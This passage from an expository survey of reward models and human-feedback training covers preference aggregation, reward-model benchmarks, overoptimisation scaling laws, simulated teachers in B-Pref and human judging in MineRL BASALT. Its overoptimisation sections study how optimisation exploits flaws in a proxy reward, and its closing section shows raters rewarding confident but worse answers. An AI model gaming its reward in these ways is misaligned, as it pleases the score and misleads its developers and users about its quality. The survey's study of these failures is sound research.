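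In a hypothetical comparison of three letters, 55% of raters rank the blunt one first, the kind one second and the vague one last, while the other 45% rank them kind, vague, blunt. The blunt letter beats each rival 55% of the time, so its Borda count, or average win rate, is 55%. The kind letter beats the vague one every time and the blunt one 45% of the time, so its Borda count is 72.5%. The reward model will therefore score the kind letter highest, although most raters prefer the blunt letter to either alternative. If the developers had left out the vague letter, the blunt one would have scored highest. The scores therefore depend on which outputs the developers chose to compare as well as on who judged them.

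Raters can also exploit this. If the blunt group falsely ranks the vague letter above the kind letter, the kind letter's count falls to 45%, the vague letter's rises to 50%, and the blunt letter wins with 55%. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters in general have an incentive to misreport their preferences this way.

Preference labels also leave out how much is at stake for each person. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college and learns from its users' choices. Most users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. Most users benefit slightly from this change, but the students who need the grant lose a great deal.

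One remedy is to fit more than one model. *PAFO* (2026) starts with a reward model trained on everyone's labels, which tends to learn the majority's preferences, then trains it further on the minority's labels to produce a second model. This requires knowing which group each rater belongs to. Siththaranjan and colleagues avoid that requirement by having the model estimate a range of possible scores for each output. In a dataset where some labels recorded which response was more helpful and others which was less harmful, their method detected the conflict without information about which criterion each label used. Penalising outputs with a wide range of scores then made the reward model much less likely to favour responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training.

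### How researchers test reward models

A typical benchmark for reward models consists of prompts, each with two or more outputs, one of which is labeled as best. A reward model's accuracy is the share of prompts for which it gives that output the highest score. The benchmark's usefulness depends on where the labels come from and on whether a more accurate reward model leads to a better language model.

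*RewardBench* (2024) established the format that later tests followed, in which each item has a prompt, a chosen output and a rejected output. Its items cover chat, reasoning and safety. According to Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, many of RewardBench's 2,985 pairs came from two earlier chatbot tests, and people checked the labels by hand. Other pairs compare working code with buggy code, or a refusal with an answer.

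RewardBench scores soon stopped being informative. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) compared 31 leading open reward models and found that as RewardBench scores rose from about 80 to above 90, results on newer benchmarks rose, fell or stayed the same. Of the top 20 models, 16 were built on the same base model or trained on very similar data.

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, made the test harder. Each prompt in most of their benchmark comes with one good answer and three bad ones, so guessing gives 25% instead of 50%, and reward models score about 20 points lower than on the original. Malik and colleagues presented it at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference. About 70% of the 1,865 prompts are unpublished questions from real users. The labels come from a different process in each of the six domains:

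| Domain | Prompts | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Two language models must agree on whether an answer is accurate |
| Precise instructions | 160 | A program checks a constraint, such as avoiding the letter "u" |
| Maths | 183 | Majority voting, then a manual check of every item |
| Safety | 450 | GPT-4o applies written rules, then a manual check of every item |
| Focus | 495 | The bad answers respond to a subtly altered prompt |
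| Ties | 102 | The researchers wrote the questions, with help from AI models |

The last domain contains questions with several equally good answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A reward model does well there if it scores every right answer above every wrong one and doesn't strongly favour one right answer over another.

Hardly any of these labels reflect a rater's taste. Malik and colleagues favored answers they could mark right or wrong because preference labels are subjective. That choice makes the benchmark easier to defend, but it also makes a high score weak evidence of how a reward model would rank two competent letters of advice.

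Malik and colleagues first tested how well the benchmark score predicts results in best-of-N sampling, where a language model writes N answers and the reward model picks one, with no further training. Each of 113 reward models chose among 16 answers to each question from seven other tests. The correlation between benchmark score and average result was 0.87. Most of those tests have checkable answers, so the correlation mainly shows that the benchmark predicts which reward models will pick correct answers.

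The benchmark score was less useful for predicting the results of training. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train the same language model with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. A very low score went with a poor result, but reward models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good language models, and some of the highest scorers produced worse ones. The poor results came from reward models built on a different base from the language model they were training, or fitted to labels on a different mix of prompts. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply a top reward model's recipe to their own base model instead of downloading that reward model.

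### Testing against people's votes

Frick and colleagues built a benchmark called Preference Proxy Evaluations, which covers human preference and correctness separately. One part contains 16,038 votes from 6,120 people on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The other part has 2,555 prompts from tests with checkable answers. Each prompt comes with 32 answers from the same model, and a program marks each answer right or wrong.

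The most accurate reward model matched 66.6% of the votes, and a group of language models judging together matched 68.6%. Since each pair has only one vote, disagreement among visitors may prevent any model from scoring much higher.

To test whether these scores predict what people think of the trained language model, Frick and colleagues trained nine copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each with a different reward model. Every reward model scored 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. Each copy then learned to favour the top-scoring answer over another from the same set through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers without a separate reinforcement learning stage. The nine copies and three unaltered models ran on Chatbot Arena for six days in September 2024, and visitors cast 12,190 votes.

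The best copy scored 1216 on the site's rating scale, the worst 1172 and the original model 1178. Four of the nine copies rated slightly below the original, so training with those reward models brought no measurable benefit. RewardBench scores correlated negatively with these results. Accuracy on the Arena votes was the best predictor, ahead of accuracy on checkable answers. The paper reports a correlation of 0.77 between its benchmark and the final ratings. A reward model's weakest category also predicted the outcome better than its average. Frick and colleagues suggest that training can exploit a weakness in any one area.

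With only nine reward models, a correlation of 0.77 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.95. Frick and colleagues also compared many measures before choosing the best, which tends to inflate the correlation of the one chosen. The benchmark votes and the final votes both came from visitors to the same website, so the result shows that one sample of those visitors' preferences predicts another. When they adjusted the final ratings for style, the vote-based measures predicted the ratings slightly less well, while the correctness measures did as well as before.

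### Why equal accuracy can lead to different results

*R-Align* (2026) used two reward models with similar scores on several benchmarks to train separate copies of the same 8-billion-parameter language model. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but one copy kept improving on tests of general ability, science, coding and instruction following, while the other's average score collapsed.

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, offer a partial explanation. Accuracy counts every wrongly ordered pair as equally bad, but the effect of a mistake depends on how likely the language model is to write the output in question. In a simplified model of training, the push towards an output is:

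push = probability of the output × (its reward − the average reward)

An excellent output with a probability of 1% that scores 0.8 above average gets a push of 0.008 (0.01 × 0.8). A mediocre one with a probability of 30% that scores 0.2 above average gets 0.06 (0.3 × 0.2), over seven times as much. Training can therefore stall around mediocre outputs for a long time. A reward model that wrongly scores the mediocre output low may speed up progress. Mistakes about outputs that the language model almost never writes make little difference.

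Shang and colleagues designed versions of accuracy that weight mistakes by the harm they do. These usually predicted the trained model's quality better than plain accuracy did, although the correlation could still be weak. Their account also fits the PPO results from RewardBench 2. If the value of a reward model depends on the language model it trains, no fixed set of outputs can rank reward models for everyone.

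Rankings also change with the choice of test items. In *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026) compared ten reward models by finding the pairs of outputs on which any two of them disagreed most. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged which output was better. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which had the highest score in Malik and colleagues' results, came last, agreeing with the judge on only 24.9% of its pairs. The average was about 50%, as expected when nearly every pair sets one reward model against another. Luo and colleagues chose pairs that caused disagreement, so they are not typical of what a reward model is given in training. A panel of people might also have ranked the ten models differently from a single model judge.

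### Reward models and evaluation metrics

Researchers in translation and summarisation were testing automatic scorers, which they call evaluation metrics, long before reward models became common. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, argues that metrics and reward models do the same job, since both give generated text a score meant to agree with human judgement. Developers use a metric to assess a system and a reward model to train one.

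The two groups of researchers rarely cite each other. Gehrmann sampled up to 300 papers per field for each year from 2021 to 2025 and found that fewer than 10% of citations crossed between the fields. This figure is approximate because the count relied on keywords in titles and abstracts.

To show what the separation costs, Gehrmann ran an older translation metric on a reward model benchmark. The task is to pick which of two translations human raters scored higher, using pairs that raters had scored similarly. CometKiwi, a metric from 2022 with 550 million parameters, competed with the two language models that had done best on the benchmark:

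| Translation direction | CometKiwi | GPT-4o | Aya Expanse 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Chinese | 86% | 80% | 79% |
| English to German | 68% | 61% | 69% |
| German to English | 59% | 71% | 62% |
| Chinese to English | 59% | 77% | 76% |

CometKiwi won at translation into Chinese, nearly tied for first into German, and clearly lost at translation from both languages into English. This shows that the benchmark's creators had left out an obvious competitor when they concluded that hard translations call for more sophisticated methods, though it doesn't show that old metrics are better in general.

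Gehrmann also tested language models on a metrics benchmark, where the task is to decide whether an article supports a summary of it. A smaller model trained for this task agreed with the human labels better than any prompted language model, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Those two agreed with each other 89% of the time, compared with 73% for human raters. The two models probably relied on similar features of the text, so their agreement is weak evidence that they were right.

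Gehrmann also questions whether general benchmarks for reward models are useful, because a company's reward model has to reflect that company's own rules, such as which requests to refuse and what language counts as offensive. If a medical company wants its chatbot to discuss drug doses and a toy company doesn't, their reward models should score the same answer differently. Gehrmann concludes that such reward models are not comparable with one another.

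The case for general benchmarks is strongest where company policy doesn't matter. Both companies need the same judgment of whether a proof is valid or a date is correct, and scores on RewardBench 2 predict best-of-N results well on tasks like these. Running such a benchmark also takes far less computation than training a language model with every candidate, and it can rule out very weak reward models. Malik and colleagues describe a good score as necessary but not sufficient for strong training results. Public benchmarks also let outsiders see which values a reward model contains, which was one of the original aims of *RewardBench*. Gehrmann too wants public standards and openness about the policies behind reward models.

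Gehrmann's objection therefore applies mainly to domains like safety, where the right label depends on whose rules are used. Safety makes up one sixth of the overall RewardBench 2 score. Readers who disagree with its safety rules can look at the other domains separately, which is a good reason to publish domain scores as well as the average. For matters of taste, a benchmark can measure against the preferences of particular people. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models fit individual users, and reports that its scores correlate better with the quality of the resulting outputs than other benchmarks' scores do.

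### Overoptimisation

A benchmark tests a reward model on outputs selected in advance, but training searches for whatever outputs score highest, including those the reward model overrates. Frick and colleagues saw this on coding problems, where many reward models began to pick worse answers as they were given more to choose from.

Measuring reward model overoptimisation precisely with people would take an enormous number of labels. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project in place of human raters. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs, always choosing the one it scored higher, and the researchers fitted smaller "proxy" reward models to those labels. They then optimised language models against the proxies and tracked the gold model's scores for their outputs.

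They measured the strength of optimisation by the KL divergence between the new language model and the starting one. This is the average, over the new model's outputs, of log(new probability ÷ starting probability), the same quantity that the InstructGPT penalty limits. For best-of-n sampling it equals log n − (n − 1) ÷ n. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fitted the gold score well:

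best-of-n: gold gain = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold gain = d × (α − β × log d)

The constants α and β differ between the two methods, and this β is unrelated to the penalty constant. Both curves rise, flatten and then fall, while the proxy's score keeps rising. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α ÷ (2β), with a gain of α² ÷ (4β), and the gain falls to zero at twice that distance. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, the gain peaks at 1.0 when the reward model picks from about 150 outputs and drops to 0.75 when it picks from about 22,000. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(α ÷ β − 1) and falls more gradually.

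Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 outputs and found that it still held for up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more labels gave higher gold scores, but training on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons had almost no effect on a proxy of any size. Adding a KL penalty did not improve the gold score at a given distance from the starting model. It had the same effect as stopping training early, though the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings.

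Independent, normally distributed noise in the proxy cannot by itself explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus such noise, and the gold score is also normally distributed. The expected gold score then rises with the proxy score, at a rate equal to the gold score's share of the proxy's variance, which is the same ratio as the reliability of a single rating. If half the variance is noise, an output that the proxy puts 2 points above average has an expected gold score 1 point above average, and more optimisation would raise it further. Since the gold score actually falls, either the noise does not fit these assumptions or the proxy makes systematic mistakes that optimisation selects for.

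Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the best achievable gain depends on the amount of preference data. In their theory, it grows roughly as:

√(the smaller of log M and K)

If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows, optimising harder stops helping once K exceeds roughly log M, so the useful amount of optimisation grows only slowly with the data. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, the peak gain followed √(log M) closely. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, a 500-fold increase, raises √(log M) by only about 40%. Plain log M fitted nearly as well for the smallest proxy, so the exact form is less certain than the slow growth.

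Both studies use a model as the final judge. Gao and colleagues' gold model scores the same response the same way every time, and it represents a single pooled set of preferences. Aouad and colleagues found the same pattern when they repeated some runs with random noise that flipped about a third of the labels, but they leave tests with human preferences to future work.

### Forecasting the gain for real raters

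Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, use human ratings to estimate the beginning of the curve before any optimisation takes place. They need a set of outputs that at least two people have rated, along with the score that the developer plans to optimise. Their formula is:

gain in human ratings ≈ A × √KL + B × KL

It has the same form as Gao and colleagues' best-of-n formula, with A in place of α and B in place of −β. A equals √2 times the correlation between the score and the human ratings, times the standard deviation of those ratings. If the correlation is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 1 point, optimising up to a KL of 0.10 should gain about 0.22 points. B corrects this estimate for the shape of the relationship between score and ratings, and is typically negative when quality levels off among the highest-scoring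 outputs.

Choi and colleagues estimated A and B from 30% of the outputs in each dataset and predicted the gain on the rest at a KL of 0.10. In three of the four tests, one rater's ratings served as the score to optimise and the other raters' average as the target. In the remaining one, GPT-4o supplied the score. The table gives the average gain and the average error of three forecasts, in each dataset's own units:

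| Outputs and score | Average gain | Error using A and B | Error using A only | Error using reliability only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, scored by a rater | 0.215 | 0.017 | 0.031 | 0.088 |
| Summaries, scored by GPT-4o | 0.068 | 0.012 | 0.017 | 0.151 |
| Translations, scored by a rater | 0.852 | 0.085 | 0.130 | 0.623 |
| Stories, scored by a rater | 0.333 | 0.015 | 0.016 | 0.021 |

The last column uses the spread of the ratings and the scores but ignores how closely the two agree. Its errors are often large, and for GPT-4o the error is more than twice the gain. Consistent ratings make it possible to measure the gain from a reward model, but they don't show how large that gain will be.

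The method applies only to very gentle optimisation. Picking the better of two outputs corresponds to a KL of about 0.19, nearly twice the largest value that Choi and colleagues checked, so the forecast covers only KL values well below those at which Gao and colleagues saw scores fall. The main tests give more weight to existing outputs with high scores and calculate how the average human rating changes, without training a language model. Choi and colleagues also trained a small language model with DPO, but the gain was about half of what ideal optimisation would have achieved at the same KL, and they measured it with a second reward model instead of human raters.

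Repeated ratings are fairly cheap compared with a failed training run. Rating 300 outputs a second time takes 300 extra judgements, which developers can reuse to assess other reward models on the same outputs. The method needs at least two numerical ratings per output, so ordinary preference labels won't work. Developers have to estimate A and B again whenever they change the reward model. If they want to please a different group of people, they have to collect new ratings from that group.

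## Comparing training methods that need a person in the loop

Choi and colleagues' forecast relies on outputs that people have already rated. Some training methods have no such fixed set because they ask a person for feedback while the model is still learning. Suppose two research groups each have a method for teaching a simulated robot to walk from a person's preferences, and want to know which learns more from the same number of answers. Running both methods on one shared set of labels wouldn't work, because the two robots will soon be doing different things and each method needs answers about its own robot.

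### Why stored labels cannot replay a training run

*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) studies methods that draw new pairs of clips from the agent's own practice at regular intervals. As in Christiano and colleagues' experiments, each answer can change the agent's behaviour and therefore the later clips. A robot that has learned to crawl produces clips of crawling, and labels for those clips are little help in judging clips from a robot that keeps falling over.

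Many methods also choose which pairs to ask raters about, often by fitting several reward models and picking the pairs on which their predictions differ most. Earlier answers then affect later questions through both the agent's behaviour and the choice of pairs. On a task with a four-legged robot, Lee and colleagues got better results from asking about uncertain pairs than from asking about random ones. A benchmark built on stored labels would leave out this selection of pairs.

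In *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Muslimani and Taylor (2024) start by giving the lowest possible reward to a batch of random, mostly useless behaviour. They train the reward model on this data and let the agent practise briefly before anyone gives feedback. This is meant to spare the teacher from commenting on obviously bad behaviour, so even the teacher's first questions are about different clips than they would be without this step.

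Researchers can avoid the problem by having people rate a fixed set of clips once and training every method on those ratings. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) does this in some experiments to isolate the effect of the formula that turns ratings into a reward. This tests the formula fairly, but it can't show how well a method selects questions for raters or how well it works as the agent's behaviour changes.

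Testing the whole method with people takes many hours. Results in reinforcement learning vary with the random seed, the number that sets a program's random choices, so researchers repeat each experiment with several seeds. Lee and colleagues used ten seeds and allowed 10,000 or 20,000 questions per run on their robot-arm tasks. At four seconds per answer, about the pace of Christiano and colleagues' contractors, 10,000 questions take 11 hours. Ten runs of one method on one task would take 111 hours, not counting any runs to try different settings. The raters also gain experience as they work, so methods tested later have more practised raters.

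### B-Pref and its simulated teachers

Lee and colleagues replace the person with a simulated teacher, whose programmed reward stays hidden from the learning method. Earlier researchers had used a teacher that always preferred the clip with the higher total reward. Lee and colleagues considered this unrealistic and added several human weaknesses. Given two clips, their teacher goes through these steps:

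1. If neither clip's total reward reaches a minimum, it skips the question.
2. If the two totals are nearly the same, it calls the clips equal, and the label counts as half a win for each.
3. Otherwise it picks a winner at random, with the better clip more likely to win.
4. With a small probability ε, it reverses its answer.

The third step uses the Bradley–Terry formula with two additions:

P(clip 1 wins) = exp(β × V₁) ÷ (exp(β × V₁) + exp(β × V₂))

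V = sum over the clip's steps of γ^(H − t) × reward at step t

H is the number of steps in the clip. The constant β sets how reliably the teacher picks the better clip. At β = 0 the teacher chooses at random, and as β grows it stops making errors. The constant γ sets how much the teacher favors later steps. Every step counts equally at γ = 1, while at γ = 0.9 the last ten steps of a 50-step clip carry about 65% of the weight, much as a person might mostly remember how a clip ended.

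The benchmark has six teachers. One is perfect, and each of the other five has a single weakness, so researchers can see the effect of each weakness separately.

| Teacher | Change from the perfect teacher |
|---|---|
| Oracle | None |
| Stoc | Chooses with noise (β = 1) |
| Mistake | Reverses 10% of its answers |
| Skip | Skips pairs in which both clips are poor |
| Equal | Calls similar clips equal |
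| Myopic | Gives more weight to recent steps (γ = 0.9) |

The thresholds for skipping and for calling a tie rise as the agent improves. Each is 10% of the current agent's average reward for a clip of that length. If the agent averages 500 points over 1,000 steps, it averages 25 points in a 50-step clip, so both thresholds are 2.5 points.

The noisy teacher's errors also depend on the stage of training. In the walking tasks, a step earns at most one point, so a good 50-step clip can score dozens of points more than a bad one, and the teacher will then almost never choose the wrong one. Early in training, when every clip scores close to zero, the teacher chooses almost at random.

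Because the true reward is known, nobody has to judge the trained agent. Lee and colleagues score a method by its normalised return:

normalised return = average return when learning from preferences ÷ average return when learning from the true reward

The return is the total reward in an episode. A score of 1 means that learning from the teacher's answers worked as well as learning from the reward itself. Two of the four tasks require a robot to walk, one on two legs and the other on four. In the other two, a robot arm has to press a button or sweep an object into a hole, and the success rate replaces the return.

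Lee and colleagues tested two methods, PrefPPO and PEBBLE. PrefPPO is an updated version of Christiano and colleagues' method. PEBBLE first lets the agent explore widely without any reward, so that its early clips are varied enough to be worth asking a person about. Whenever the reward model changes, PEBBLE also recalculates the rewards for everything the agent has done so far. PEBBLE did better than PrefPPO on most tasks.

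Both methods learned fairly efficiently from the teachers that never gave a wrong label (Oracle, Skip and Equal), but they often did badly with Mistake and Stoc. Treating every label as slightly uncertain, a common remedy, barely helped. On the four-legged robot, Skip and Equal were more useful than Oracle, perhaps because Oracle has to choose between two clips even when the difference is trivial.

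*Residual Reward Models* (Cao, Rogel-García et al., 2025) shows how much a few wrong labels can matter. In the paper's version of the button task, an agent trained on the true reward succeeded every time. An existing preference-based method succeeded 16% of the time with 10% wrong labels and 2.3% with 15%. The paper's own method, which starts with a rough hand-written reward and uses preferences only to correct it, succeeded 99% of the time with 10% wrong labels and 46% with 15%. A test with only correct labels would not have measured this difference in robustness.

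A realistic error rate is hard to determine. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, and so get 5% of clear-cut pairs wrong, half the Mistake teacher's rate. The InstructGPT contractors disagreed with each other on 27% of pairs, but much of that could be due to differences in taste or close calls. The Mistake teacher gets obvious pairs wrong as often as close ones, whereas people presumably make most of their errors on close ones. Those errors probably do less damage, since choosing the slightly worse of two similar clips distorts the reward model less than preferring a clip of a fall to one of a walk.

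### BASALT and its human judges

Tasks with a programmed reward can make learning from feedback look easier than it is. Shah, Wild and colleagues (2021), in *NeurIPS 2021 Competition proposal*, point out that in many Atari games an agent that doesn't play properly gets stuck or dies. Agents driven only by curiosity therefore score well without learning what anyone wants. In a simulated hopping task, an agent that received the same reward at every step still reached about a third of an expert's score, because the task mostly consists of staying upright. A method tested on such tasks gets some of its score from the environment rather than the teacher.

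Their alternative was MineRL BASALT, a competition in the video game Minecraft, where players can pursue almost any goal. It had four tasks, which the organisers described only in words: find a cave, build a waterfall and take a scenic picture of it, pen a pair of animals in a village, and build a house that matches the village without damaging anything. It is hard to write a program that detects whether a picture is scenic. Teams could use any training method, as long as they did not extract hidden information from the game. About 300 people registered, and ten teams submitted agents for all four tasks.

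*Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes how the judging worked. The organisers recorded each agent in test worlds. A contractor watched videos of two agents in the same world and decided which had done the task better. The TrueSkill rating system turned these decisions into scores by estimating each agent's skill and the uncertainty of that estimate, then updating both after every comparison. A reasonably stable ranking took thousands of comparisons.

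To combine the four tasks, the organisers rescaled each TrueSkill score x using the mean μ and standard deviation σ of all the scores on that task, and then averaged the results:

task score = (x − μ) ÷ max(σ, 1)

The minimum of 1 prevents tiny differences from deciding the competition when all the agents do about equally well on a task. These are the scores of the top four teams and of a baseline that simply imitated human players:

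| Task | KAIROS | obsidian | NotYourRL | mina | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cave | −0.23 | 1.07 | 0.44 | 0.80 | −0.26 |
| Waterfall | 2.81 | 0.21 | 0.13 | −0.71 | −0.43 |
| Animal pen | 0.15 | 1.00 | 1.59 | −0.08 | −0.04 |
| House | −0.06 | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.18 | −0.12 |
| Average of the four | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.05 | −0.21 |

Only 0.12 points separate first place from third, and the organisers say a second round of judging could plausibly have changed the order of the top three. TrueSkill's estimate of the error in one agent's score on one task was typically about 0.7. If the errors are independent, the difference between two teams' averages has an error of nearly 0.5, four times the gap between first and third. That estimate is probably too high, because all eleven scores on the house task are within 0.30 of each other, which would be very unlikely with errors of 0.7. But even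 a much smaller error would leave the order of the top three in doubt.

The choice of tasks mattered at least as much as the judges. KAIROS won because of its score on the waterfall task. On the average of the other three tasks, it would have come fourth and obsidian would have won. More judging would make each task's scores more precise, but it could not determine how much weight the waterfall task should have.

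The scores also apply only within this group of agents, because TrueSkill measures them against each other. Shah and colleagues therefore warn against comparing scores from different years. A team whose score falls from 0.6 one year to 0.3 the next may have built a better agent but faced stronger competitors.

#### Live feedback in the competition

The organisers also planned for methods that need a person during training. They retrained the top entries with up to four days of computing and ten hours of live human feedback per team, then checked that the new agents behaved like the submitted ones. Any program that used live feedback needed an English-language interface that a person could learn in 30 minutes.

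None of the top teams used live feedback, so nobody found out whether ten hours with a new person would have produced a similar agent. The retraining was meant to catch cheating, and the submitted agents determined the winners. The final scores therefore cover only one trained agent per team and task, and don't show how much a team's result would change with another seed or teacher, which researchers need to know to compare training methods.

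NotYourRL came closest to training on preferences. The team fitted a reward model to pairs of clips, but ran out of time to collect human judgements, so they used a program to label the pairs. The program ranked clips of human players above clips of the agent, clips of the agent above clips of random behaviour, and later clips above earlier ones. The reward model predicted these labels with over 80% accuracy on all four tasks, but training on its scores did not visibly improve the agent. The team dropped the reward model and submitted an agent trained only by imitation.

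The team suspected that a model could tell the good and bad clips apart without learning much about the task. For example, it might recognise a human player by smooth camera movements, but it would learn little from that about where to put a waterfall. As in the reward model benchmarks, high accuracy didn't lead to a better trained agent. This isn't evidence against human feedback, because no person labelled the clips.

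#### The cost of judging, and a stored leaderboard

In the proposal, Shah and colleagues expected judging to cost about $100 per submission, too much to repeat throughout the competition. Instead, they set up a public leaderboard where participants and volunteers judged the agents. Participants and volunteers made too few comparisons for the leaderboard to be reliable, and the final ranking was completely different from it. Teams therefore had little idea whether a change had improved their agent, which Shah and colleagues list as one likely reason few people took part. They recommend allowing three months for judging in future.

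In *BEDD*, Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023) made some of this judging reusable by publishing 3,049 comparisons from the 2022 competition. The comparisons took 65 workers 273 hours and cover 17 players: 13 teams' entries, an imitation baseline, an agent that acts at random, and two of the researchers. For each pair, a worker said which player did better, explained why, and answered several narrower questions, such as which player seemed more human.

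The best team's agent built waterfalls almost as often as the human players did, but the workers rated it much lower on choosing a good location and taking a good picture, which helps to explain the scores. The random agent is a check on the workers, since it should do badly on almost everything except avoiding harm.

The dataset is a fixed leaderboard for these 17 agents. To add a new one, researchers must show its videos to people, and Milani and colleagues require human judges for any final result. Each existing agent took part in about 360 comparisons, which averaged just over five minutes each, so the same number for a new agent would take about 32 hours. That is far less than the 273 hours the original comparisons took, but the new judges may have different standards from the original workers, and researchers can't detect this from the stored verdicts unless the new judges also judge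 some of the old pairs again.

### How closely simulated teachers resemble people

Simulation allows experiments on a scale that would be impractical with people. Muslimani and Taylor tested their pretraining step with four existing methods on nine robot tasks. They ran each combination with and without the step, using five seeds, for 360 training runs in total. The step significantly improved learning in 23 of the 36 combinations and never made it significantly worse. Anyone with the code can easily repeat such runs, and the true reward measures exactly how well each agent has learned. Shah and colleagues, who designed BASALT around human judges, suggested in their proposal that teams use simulated comparisons for quick trials.

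Muslimani and Taylor nevertheless call tests with real people essential, and ran a study with 16 participants. They point to earlier work in which preference-learning methods performed differently with simulated and human feedback. Kharyal and colleagues report that Muslimani and Taylor reviewed research from 2012 to 2024 and found that fewer than half of the proposed methods had been tried with people other than the researchers. Researchers know what their method is meant to learn, so their answers may be unusually consistent and helpful.

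Kharyal and colleagues compared people's judgements with a programmed reward. Eight participants each rated 100 clips of a simulated robot doing one or both of two tasks. They chose how many rating levels to use, and used between 4 and 12. They often gave different ratings to clips that had earned similar rewards, which a simulated rater would never do. Some assigned a level to only one clip, whereas the simulated datasets had the same number of clips at each level.

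These differences affected training less than one might expect. Kharyal and colleagues' method did only slightly worse with human ratings than with simulated ones. It also beat an earlier rating-based method with both kinds of ratings, so in this case the simulated ratings ranked the two methods correctly. That is encouraging for simulated benchmarks, whose main purpose is to rank methods.

But the study is small, and it used a fixed set of clips, so it did not test methods that select which clips people rate. It also measured success by the programmed reward. If a participant rated a clip lower because the movement looked jerky, and the agent then learned to move smoothly, the score would not reflect that improvement and might fall. To test whether the agent learned what the participants wanted, they would have to judge the trained agent themselves.

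Cao and colleagues also tested live feedback from five volunteers, who answered 400 questions while a simulated robot arm learned to open a window. The new method again learned faster than PEBBLE. However, the screen showed each clip's total programmed reward as a rough guide. The volunteers could overrule it, but anyone who was unsure could pick the clip with the higher number. The study shows that the method can work with a few hundred human answers, but it provides little evidence of how people would answer without that hint.

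#### Simulating raters with a large reward model

Chatbot answers have no programmed reward for a simulated teacher to use, so Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) use a reward model in the Google DeepMind paper *Efficient Exploration at Scale*. The model is based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a large language model, and trained on real human feedback. It scores both answers in a pair, the Bradley–Terry formula converts the scores into the probability that each answer is preferred, and a random draw using those probabilities picks one. Gao and colleagues' gold reward model also stood in for people, but without the random draw.

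Asghari and colleagues used these choices to train a language model with 9 billion parameters. Their standard method collects all the choices on the starting model's answers before training begins. Their new method updates the reward model and the language model after every 64 choices. For each prompt, the language model writes 16 answers, and 100 small networks attached to the reward model each predict which answer in every pair a rater would choose. The method then collects a choice on the pair for which the predictions vary most. With fewer than 20,000 choices, the new method matched the result that the standard method reached with 200,000.

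That comparison would be very expensive with human raters. If a rater needs a minute to read and compare two answers, 200,000 choices take more than 3,300 hours for one run of one method. Simulation also let the team try several versions of each method before choosing the final ones.

The saving may be smaller with real raters. The simulator generates its choices using exactly the formula that the reward model assumes raters follow. Its answers all come from a single set of preferences and contain no errors from fatigue or misread questions. Human raters differ from one another, and the pairs on which the networks' predictions vary most could be pairs on which people disagree or have no firm opinion. The method would then ask about the pairs for which human answers are least informative.

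The simulator also judges the final result. The reported win rate is the average probability, over 1,000 new prompts, that it would prefer the trained model's answer to the starting model's. If the simulator favors something that people don't, such as a certain layout, a method that learns this preference quickly will score well. Asghari and colleagues argue that their results are more likely to carry over to people because the simulator is much larger than the model being trained, which makes its choices complex. That complexity makes the simulator harder to imitate, but it doesn't bring its preferences closer to those of people.

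They also project that a million choices with the new method would match a billion with the standard one, a thousandfold saving. The projection extends a fitted curve for the standard method to 5,000 times the largest number of choices they tested. Outsiders would have trouble checking even the tenfold saving, because the prompts come from an internal collection and the paper deliberately leaves out some details needed to repeat the work. B-Pref, by contrast, comes with public code for its teachers and tasks.

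As a modest first check, researchers could ask people to choose between the final models' answers to the 1,000 test prompts. Those choices would show whether the model trained on 20,000 simulated choices is as good as the one trained on 200,000. To test whether the new method needs so few choices from real raters, researchers would have to collect those 20,000 choices from people while the model trains.

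## When human approval both trains and tests a model

People can both train a model and judge the result, as Asghari and colleagues' simulator did with a language model. Suppose most readers trust confident letters of advice more than hesitant ones, even when the confident advice is worse. Raters with this weakness will reward confidence during training. If the developers then hire similar raters to test the model, those raters will prefer its new, more confident letters, and the test will show progress whether or not the advice is better.

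A simple model of a rating separates two kinds of mistake:

rating = quality + shared error + individual error

When raters of one kind misjudge an output in the same direction, averaging their ratings doesn't remove the shared error. Suppose that quality and shared error vary independently and normally across outputs, and that shared error has half the variance of quality. Outputs that a large panel rates 1 point above average are then only 0.67 points better on average, and the other 0.33 points are shared error. A second panel of the same kind would still rate them 1 point above average. Training on these ratings can make shared error an even larger part of the gain, because training changes outputs as well as selecting among them. If a model learns a confident tone more easily than sound judgement, most of its gain in ratings may be shared error.

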